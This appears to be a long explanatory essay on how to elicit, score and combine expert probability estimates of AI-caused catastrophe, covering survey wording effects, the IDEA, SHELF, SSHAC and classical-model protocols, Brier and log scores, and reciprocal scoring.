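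The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows which mattered more. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the 1-in-X format. Within each pair, one group would see examples of common events and the other would see examples of rare ones.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. One employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect in the main tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the experts never answered in the second format. If that format had lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 100, their 3% for extinction by 2100 would have become 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger said on 80,000 Hours that "we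 don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Numbers in the background material can also influence answers, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a higher number gave higher answers to an unrelated question. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that others hadn't wanted to go above the highest published estimates, which were about 10%.

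*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a guide for conservation decision-makers, argues that experts don't have finished probability distributions in their heads. The procedure used to question them partly shapes their beliefs, so no format is neutral. An organiser can still choose one deliberately and test how much the choice affects the answers.

### What AI researchers say when the wording changes

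AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, gives randomly chosen AI researchers different versions of the same question. Its most recent survey with published results is from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out in a journal in October 2025 but describes that same survey, so its figures reflect opinion from 2023. Katja Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

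In one comparison, respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years, while the other half received fixed dates and gave the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed dates. Fixed dates also led to later estimates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so this effect is well established.

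Another comparison produced a larger gap. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would remain out of reach for another 69 years. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further off.

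The survey included three wordings of a question about extinction and a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Share answering 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 51% | 10% |
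| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad", for example extinction | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general claim that includes it, but the medians exaggerate the difference. Many respondents choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half answer 10% or more. The shares who did so, 47% and 51%, are close enough for the difference to be chance. The gap between 51% and 41% is too large to be chance, but those two questions differ in cause and deadline.

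Wording changed the researchers' median probability of extinction by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of 600,000 or more in the experiment with the public. This is some reassurance about the survey's wording, but it doesn't show whether the format affected the answers, because all four versions asked for percentages.

An organiser can also misreport the answers to a clear question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average for "rapid" was 23%, which the first report presented as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of the panel is not a probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain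 that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report.

### IDEA: private answers before and after a discussion

Researchers have developed several standard procedures to reduce such problems. One is the IDEA protocol, named for its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It resembles the Delphi method but allows experts to talk to one another.

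1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately sends an answer to a facilitator.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows the group all the answers, ideally without names. The experts compare evidence and settle what the words in the question mean.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

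In IDEA, each expert gives four answers about an unknown quantity, in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Experts choose their own confidence level because they are poor at producing an interval that matches a level set for them. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports that when people say they are 90% certain of an interval, it typically contains the true value half the time or less.

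Suppose an expert's best guess is that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the expert is 60% confident that the share will be between 10% and 30%. To compare this range with other experts' answers, the facilitator can stretch it to 90% confidence by multiplying each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60. The lower limit becomes 18 − 8 × 1.5, or 6%, and the upper limit becomes 18 + 12 × 1.5, or 36%. This simple rule fails for values near zero. For example, an original lower limit of 4% would become −3%.

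For an event that either happens or doesn't, experts give only a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best estimate. They consider the evidence that points each way before giving the limits. IDEA's developers drop the question about confidence because, for a one-off event, it is unclear what the limits measure. If C says that the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 10%, nothing that happens by 2100 could show whether that range contained the right value. The purpose of the limits is to make C think harder about the best estimate of 1%.

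IDEA's developers refined the method in a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most questions resolved within a year, so the competition could test accuracy on ordinary political events, but it couldn't show whether anyone can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless uses IDEA to estimate the separate parts of AI risk models.

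### SHELF: the view of an impartial observer

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and designed its instructions so that an untrained facilitator could follow them. SHELF's goal is a single probability distribution that the whole group can accept.

A SHELF workshop starts with training and a review of the evidence. Each expert then privately makes judgments about the unknown quantity, using one of several methods that O'Hagan (2023) teaches in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*. In the quartile method, the expert divides the possible values into four equally likely ranges. In the roulette method, the expert places counters on a grid, with more counters where the true value seems more likely to be.

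The facilitator next shows the group the individual distributions and leads a discussion of why they differ. The experts then judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. They give that observer's probability that the quantity exceeds various values, and the facilitator fits a curve to the answers. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes the result as a consensus, but the experts don't have to give up their own opinions. An expert whose own estimate is still 25% can accept that the observer would settle on a lower figure.

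This works best when experts disagree because they hold different evidence, which they can share in the discussion. If B and E differ in their priors instead, each will imagine an observer who shares their own. Asking the observer to treat both sides equally doesn't settle the answer either, because there is more than one way to average 0.1% and 25%. The ordinary average is about 12.6%, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1.6%.

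SHELF's usual methods are also awkward for tiny probabilities. If an expert has 20 roulette counters, each represents 5%. For one counter to represent 0.1%, the expert would need a thousand. Quartiles mostly describe the middle of a distribution, but a catastrophe may lie far out in its tail.

### SSHAC: the range of defensible views

Seismologists faced a version of the AI problem in the 1980s, when two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different results for the same sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and a research institute funded by electricity companies set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. In 1997 the committee concluded that many of the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

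Its process tries to capture the "centre, body and range" of scientific opinion rather than reach a consensus. The centre is the best-supported estimates, the body is the bulk of the distribution around them, and the range extends to less likely interpretations that someone could still defend. The original guidelines described the goal as the distribution that the informed technical community would reach if it carried out the study. The regulator's 2012 guidance refers instead to technically defensible interpretations, which makes it clearer that the process is not a poll.

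SSHAC studies come in four levels of effort. In a Level 3 study, which nuclear projects often use, people have distinct roles:

- Resource experts present data without arguing for an interpretation.
- Proponents argue for a particular model and answer challenges to it.
- Evaluators and integrators weigh the models and build the final distribution.
- Peer reviewers observe the work and object if the team ignores a defensible view or fails to justify a weight.

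The team usually holds three workshops. In the first, it identifies the important questions and the available data. In the second, proponents present competing interpretations and criticise one another's. The integrators then build a preliminary model and use the third workshop to examine which assumptions affect its result most. Their report gives reasons for including, weighting or rejecting each interpretation.

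In an AI study, E would be a natural proponent. E could argue that catastrophe is the default outcome, and B could argue that it would take a long series of failures. The integrators would then decide how much weight to give each argument, regardless of how many experts support it. If they found E's reasoning defensible, the published range would still include high probabilities, even if the other four panel members disagreed.

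SSHAC has an advantage with rare events because seismologists do not have to guess directly how often a plant will experience extreme shaking, such as the kind expected once in 10,000 years. They estimate how often faults produce earthquakes, how large those earthquakes can be and how the ground responds, and a calculation combines the answers. Past earthquakes and ground measurements limit which estimates they can defend. There is much less evidence of this kind about AI takeover, so the result of a SSHAC study would depend more on who served as integrators.

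| Protocol | Who determines the final answer | What the answer represents | Usual time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | A formula applied to private second estimates | The combined judgment of these experts | Days to weeks, often online |
| SHELF | The group, with a facilitator | The view of a rational impartial observer | One or more days in a workshop |
| SSHAC, Level 3 | A team of integrators, with peer review | The centre, body and range of defensible views | Often several years |

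A fourth protocol, Roger Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

### What would suit AI researchers

None of these protocols was designed for people who work in a fast-moving industry and may have spent years defending a view about its dangers. An organiser will probably do best by combining parts of all three.

When probabilities are tiny, the answer scale should make the differences between them visible. Experts can first choose a range spanning one power of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Reference events can help them interpret each step on the scale. There is good evidence that people make fewer reasoning errors with frequencies such as 3 in 100 than with decimals such as 0.03, but no comparable evidence that a scale with reference events makes extinction forecasts more accurate. The public experiment shows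 only that such a scale can change answers enormously, so the reference events should be spread evenly from common to rare.

Most AI researchers have no training in forecasting, and some of their mistakes are easy to catch. A participant in the 2022 tournament recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Software can flag such an answer before the expert submits it. Asking for the probability that the event will not happen also helps. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites an experiment in which this made probabilities more accurate and coherent, and another in which people became better calibrated after listing reasons against their own answers. Those experiments used questions with known answers, but it is a reasonable guess that the same techniques help with questions about 2100.

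A researcher who has publicly warned of catastrophe, or publicly dismissed it, may find it embarrassing to report a change of mind. If experts give their first estimates privately, they commit to a number before they hear from anyone famous, and the organiser gets a baseline for measuring convergence. Anonymity makes the number easier to revise later. Research on groups supports both measures, since people often hide doubts that could damage their reputation. But in a small field, colleagues may recognise one another's arguments, and people remain attached to their own views even when they are anonymous. In the SSHAC process, committed experts instead argue openly as proponents while other people assign the weights.

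Commercial interests are harder to deal with, partly because it is unclear which way they bias an estimate. An employee of an AI company might play down the risk to avoid regulation, or emphasise it to make the company's products sound powerful. Vague questions make such bias easier, because an expert can choose a meaning for an undefined term like "catastrophe" that produces a convenient number without saying anything false. Precise definitions prevent this, but they can't stop an expert from adjusting the number itself. Organisers can also recruit from several employers, ask experts to declare financial interests, and publish results for each group separately. No experiment has yet measured how much these steps reduce bias in forecasts of AI catastrophe.

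Busy people will answer a few questions more carefully than many. The tournament had 59 questions, and one superforecaster who took part thought this had spread the debate too thinly. AI Impacts avoided overloading respondents by showing each of them only four of its 39 tasks, chosen at random, and still got about 250 answers per task. However, this means nobody can compare one person's answers across all 39. For a panel on catastrophe, it would be better to ask everyone the main question and divide the others among the panelists.

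Written reasons take more time but are worth requesting for the main question. They can show an organiser when a surprising number came from a misreading, as may have happened with one of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also reveal gaps in what experts have read. Field found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, so a short glossary would be useful. It should explain the terms without listing other people's probabilities, which could anchor the experts' own estimates.

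Fast-changing evidence is the strongest reason to avoid a study that takes years. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Later forecasts became outdated even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

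Asking the same people the same question at regular intervals can show whether their opinions have changed, provided the wording stays fixed and the organiser separates changes of mind from changes in who responds. It can't show whether the new answers are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the panel updated its answers to a question from its opening wave, about a year after first answering it.

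### Rewriting a vague question

If an organiser asks "How likely is AI to lead to catastrophe?", one expert might include a permanent AI takeover in which most people survive, while another might think only of mass death.

The organiser first has to choose an event, and picks the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The question should count only deaths that AI causes, because about 60 million people die each year without any catastrophe. Over five years that comes to roughly 300 million, more than a third of the 800 million needed.

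Defining "causes" is more difficult. AI will probably play some part in every future war, if only because officers use it to write emails. The organiser therefore compares what happens with what would have happened if everyone had only the software of 2015. This comparison involves some guesswork, but it excludes a nuclear war that would have broken out anyway and includes a pathogen that nobody could have designed without modern AI. The revised question reads:

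> What is the probability that, in at least one five-year period between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2100 (inclusive), AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period? Count only deaths that would very probably not have occurred in that period if people had had access only to software available in 2015. Do not assume that any particular AI system will be built. Allow for whatever you expect companies and governments to do.

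Before asking for a number, the organiser has each expert sort four invented cases.

| Case | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A group uses AI to design a pathogen, which kills an eighth of humanity in two years | Yes |
| AI systems take permanent control of every government, and nobody dies | No, because there are no deaths |
| AI-run cyberattacks cause a famine that kills an eighth of humanity, spread evenly over 12 years | No, because only about 5% die in any five years |
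| Leaders start a nuclear war that would have happened with the software of 2015, and it kills a quarter of humanity | No, because AI did not cause it |

Experts who sort a case wrongly can reread the definition before the mistake affects their probability. Those who think the second case is the most important danger can say so and answer a separate question about it, instead of including it in their answer to this one.

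Next, each expert writes down the strongest reason to expect a very low probability and the strongest reason to expect a high one. As in the IDEA protocol, they then give the lowest and highest probabilities they find reasonable before giving a best estimate. To find the right power of ten, they can compare the event with increasingly long runs of heads in coin tosses, which lack the emotional associations of lightning or car accidents.

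| Probability | An event in this range |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 3 heads in a row (1 in 8) |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 5 heads in a row (1 in 32) |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 8 heads in a row (1 in 256) |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 12 heads in a row (1 in 4,096) |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 15 heads in a row (1 in 32,768) |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 18 heads in a row (1 in 262,144) |
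| Less than 1 in a million | 21 heads in a row (1 in 2,097,152) |

When an expert enters 0.2%, the screen also shows 1 in 500 and a 99.8% chance that no such catastrophe happens. The expert then answers the same question with deadlines of 2035 and 2050. Someone who gives 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100 implies a 16.7% chance (0.15/0.90) of a first catastrophe between those dates if none has happened by 2050. The organiser can show that figure on the screen and ask whether the expert believes it. Nobody sees anyone else's answers until everyone has submitted their first estimates. After an anonymous discussion, everyone answers again, and the organiser repeats the whole exercise six months later with the same wording.

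The ladder could act as an anchor, because some people will assume a sensible answer lies near the middle. The organiser can check this by randomly giving half the experts the ladder and the other half an empty box that accepts either a percentage or a 1-in-X answer. If the medians of two large groups were 0.1% and 2%, the format alone would probably account for the 20-fold difference, and the organiser should publish both figures.

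## Judging experts' forecasts of events that cannot yet be checked

An organiser can learn what B and E believe by asking a carefully worded question, but their answers won't show which of them to trust, and the organiser can't wait until 2100 to find out.

Checking forecasts of rare events requires very long records. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 1,000 unrelated disasters. If the expert is right, about one should happen. If the true probability is twice as high, about two should happen, but there is still a 41% chance of seeing one or none. With 10,000 disasters, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, and an observer who used 15 as the cutoff between the two would still misjudge the expert roughly one time in ten.

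Researchers have tried three ways to judge experts whose forecasts cannot yet be checked. They score the experts on related questions that will resolve soon, test them on quantities whose values are already known, or score them on how well they predict one another's answers.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81.

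The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If C believes the probability is 1% and reports f, the expected score is 0.01 × (1 − f)² + 0.99 × f², which is lowest when f is 0.01. If the penalty were the distance between f and the outcome x, C would do best by reporting zero.

A proper scoring rule can still barely distinguish between small probabilities. If the true probability is 1%, A's answer of 0.01% adds about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, and E's answer of 25% adds 0.058. E's penalty is almost 600 times A's, although A is wrong by a factor of 100 and E by a factor of 25. The logarithmic score, −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, gives A a relatively larger penalty, so E's expected penalty is only about seven times A's.

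| Expert | Probability | Brier score, no catastrophe | Brier score, catastrophe | Log score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| C | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| D | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| E | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.4 |

If 2100 passes without a catastrophe, A will have the best score under both rules. That would be weak evidence for A's view, because the outcome is only a third more likely under A's forecast (99.99%) than under E's (75%).

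### The tournament's short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

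Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
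| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so they count as little more than one observation. The Olympiad result alone was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That ratio is probably a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the combined ratio of about 65, which treats each group as one forecaster and the four outcomes as unrelated.

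On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On all of these questions, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters. The AI experts may have been right partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI did progress quickly.

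Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Relying on such questions is a serious weakness in a test of people who forecast catastrophes, because someone who always expects things to continue as usual will look skilled until the first disaster.

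Participants' short-term accuracy did not correlate with their long-term risk estimates. This is evidence against a strong link, but a modest one could still exist. With 38 questions and participants of such similar skill, luck probably had a large effect on the accuracy rankings. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only about 0.22.

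More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Forecasts of AI progress still lag behind actual progress. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

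### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the organiser tests experts before using their answers. The organiser adds seed questions from the experts' field, whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes how scores for calibration and information combine into a weight for each expert.

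The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p and the observed shares s. The mismatch between them is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With N seed questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p).

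Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. For the first expert, 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values fall into the four ranges, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1. The mismatch is 0.022 and the calibration score is 0.83. For the second, five true values fall into each range, so half of them lie outside the middle two ranges, which should contain 90%. The mismatch is 0.51 and the score is 0.00014.

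The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of a wide background range that the expert's i-th range covers. For a question about the percentage of work hours that AI assists, with a background range of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 10, 18 and 30 scores 1.2, and one who answers 5, 20 and 60 scores 0.44. The model averages this score over the questions.

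An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and is zero if calibration is below a chosen cutoff. The product depends mostly on calibration. In the example above, the first expert's calibration score is 6,000 times the second's. Even if the second expert's information score were three times the first's, the second would get only about 1/2,000 of the first's weight.

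In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on such tests. Weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative combined results than weighting them equally.

If researchers use the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, part of that advantage is built in. *Validation and Expert Judgement* calls this in-sample validation, and performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies when tested this way. When researchers instead set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest, which is a harder test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33. That result would have a probability of about 0.001 if neither method were better.

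That is good evidence that the weights measure something real, but there are reasons for doubt. The decision analyst Robert Clemen, an early critic, found no clear advantage when he held out one question at a time. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several such tests by other researchers. The 26 wins also depend on a measure that multiplies accuracy by information, much like the formula that sets the weights. And if a study has 15 seed questions, holding out 20% leaves only three to test on.

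### What to ask AI researchers

A useful seed question about AI has a numerical answer that the experts don't already know, and answering it takes some of the same judgment as the question about catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers some candidates from a survey in which 421 people, mostly early-career and worried about AI, forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025.

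| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
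| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were closer on some benchmarks than on revenue or public concern, so an organiser who used only benchmarks would learn little about who understands AI's effects on the world. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith's catastrophe a 65% chance, came 41st of 413, which is a good result but rests on about ten questions.

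Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most over whether people would correct a serious failure in time, so some seed questions should be about correction. An organiser could ask how many days AI companies took to fix dangerous flaws that outsiders reported, or what percentage of last year's recorded AI accidents led a company to withdraw a product. Experts probably won't have looked these numbers up. Many researchers follow benchmarks closely, so questions about those would need to use unpublished results or figures due in a few weeks.

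Even ideal seed questions can't test very small probabilities. If the expert is well calibrated, the organiser expects about one true value in 20 to fall below the expert's 5% limit. Twenty questions therefore provide a rough check on the expert's 5% estimates, but are far too few to check an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

### Scoring people on one another's answers

Reciprocal scoring can be used when the true answer is unknown. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and the prize shrinks with the square of the distance between the prediction and that median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and reason well should do the same, because the truth is then the best guide to that team's median.

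The method can also reward people for matching a careless answer. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, even zero, none of them gains by switching alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number.

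The researchers tested the method on 1,284 members of the public in June 2021. The questions concerned Covid-19, the weather, share prices and oil prices at the end of that month, so they could check the answers. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. People in the first could win $100 for accuracy, people in the second could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and people in the third entered a lottery unrelated to accuracy.

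| Group | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. People rewarded for matching superforecasters gave best guesses as accurate as those of people rewarded for accuracy, though their ranges were slightly worse. But the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for an accuracy prize, so the forecasts being matched were still checked against real outcomes. For extinction by 2100, neither team's answers would be checked this way.

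In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, and the teams' answers converged. However, the prize rewards agreement, so agreement can't be evidence of accuracy.

The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same number is implausible for AI catastrophe, since B and E have both studied the arguments and each knows that the other disagrees. In the paper's mathematical model, forecasters report a weighted average of their own belief and what they expect others to say. Suppose B and E both expect the other team's median to be 2%, and care nine times as much about the prize as about reporting their own view. B reports (0.1% + 9 × 2%)/10, or 1.8%, and E reports (25% + 9 × 2%)/10, or 4.3%. Their reports differ by a factor of 2.4, while their beliefs still differ by a factor of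 250.

If the other team's median is wrong, the prize encourages forecasters to repeat the error. They could also converge on a published figure that none of them believes. The 5% that recurred in the tournament's briefing on AI, for example, would be an obvious choice.

Private knowledge creates a related problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team won't discover. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. A large team helps when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when the team has heard the forecaster's argument and rejected it.

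The method is better for checking whether people understand their opponents than for estimating a risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues also suggest having forecasters predict how insightful others will find an explanation or how informative they will find a question. An organiser who wants an honest probability of catastrophe should ask for it separately and offer no prize for agreement.

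### The question about rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about rapid progress shows how easily these two kinds of answer get mixed up, since the institute first reported a predicted share of the panel as a probability. In a critique, titotal distinguished three questions that a panelist might have answered:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
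- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the most common choice if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The panelist's answer to the second question is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. For the third, suppose the panelist expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Under the squared-error penalty the institute used, the best answer is the average, 35%. Under an absolute-error penalty, it is 20%, because the panelist gives that outcome a 77% chance. The same beliefs can therefore produce answers of 23%, 36%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the penalty.

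The institute asked about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own answer, which will be "rapid" whatever happens, from what that panelist expects everyone else to say. He also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence.

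The institute's corrected wording doesn't show how panelists understood the question, which ran to more than three pages. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal suggested asking people for both their own probabilities and their predictions about the panel, so that the institute could score the predictions and report the probabilities.

In spring 2026, the panel answered a clearer question of this type. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. That probability still depends on who is on the panel and how they interpret the definition.

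### How much a good record is worth

Few studies have followed forecasts long enough to test whether skill lasts. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.034 on their subject, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Specialists in borders and secession scored 0.097 on theirs, slightly worse than the 0.092 of non-specialists. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over 25 years, but only in some subjects.

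These results come from small groups, with 11 proliferation specialists in 1997 and four in 1988. Three of the 21 possible nuclear powers in the 1988 survey became nuclear powers within 25 years, so such events were far more common than global catastrophes. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, rounding any probability closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

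A good record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of the other steps to catastrophe. The arrival of capable AI systems is only one of Carlsmith's six premises, and the superforecasters already gave it 80%. If they raised it to 100% because of their poor record on AI benchmarks, their overall probability of catastrophe would rise only from 1% to 1.25%. It would rise further if they also concluded that faster progress leaves less time to correct failures, but benchmarks can't show whether that is true.

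A bad record is more informative than a good one when an expert claims to be nearly certain. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value half the time is overconfident even on questions with plenty of data. An organiser then has good reason to doubt that expert's estimate of 0.01% for a catastrophe by 2100, and would have just as much reason to doubt an estimate of 99%.

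## Combining many probabilities into one

No track record shows whether A or E is the better judge of catastrophe, so anyone who wants a single figure has to combine the panel's five answers without knowing which to trust. An organiser can weight the experts unequally after testing them on seed questions, but most examples here use equal weights. Even with equal weights, three common formulas give 6.2%, 1% and 0.7% for the same five answers.

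### Three averages of one panel

Taking the arithmetic mean of n experts' probabilities is also called linear pooling:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
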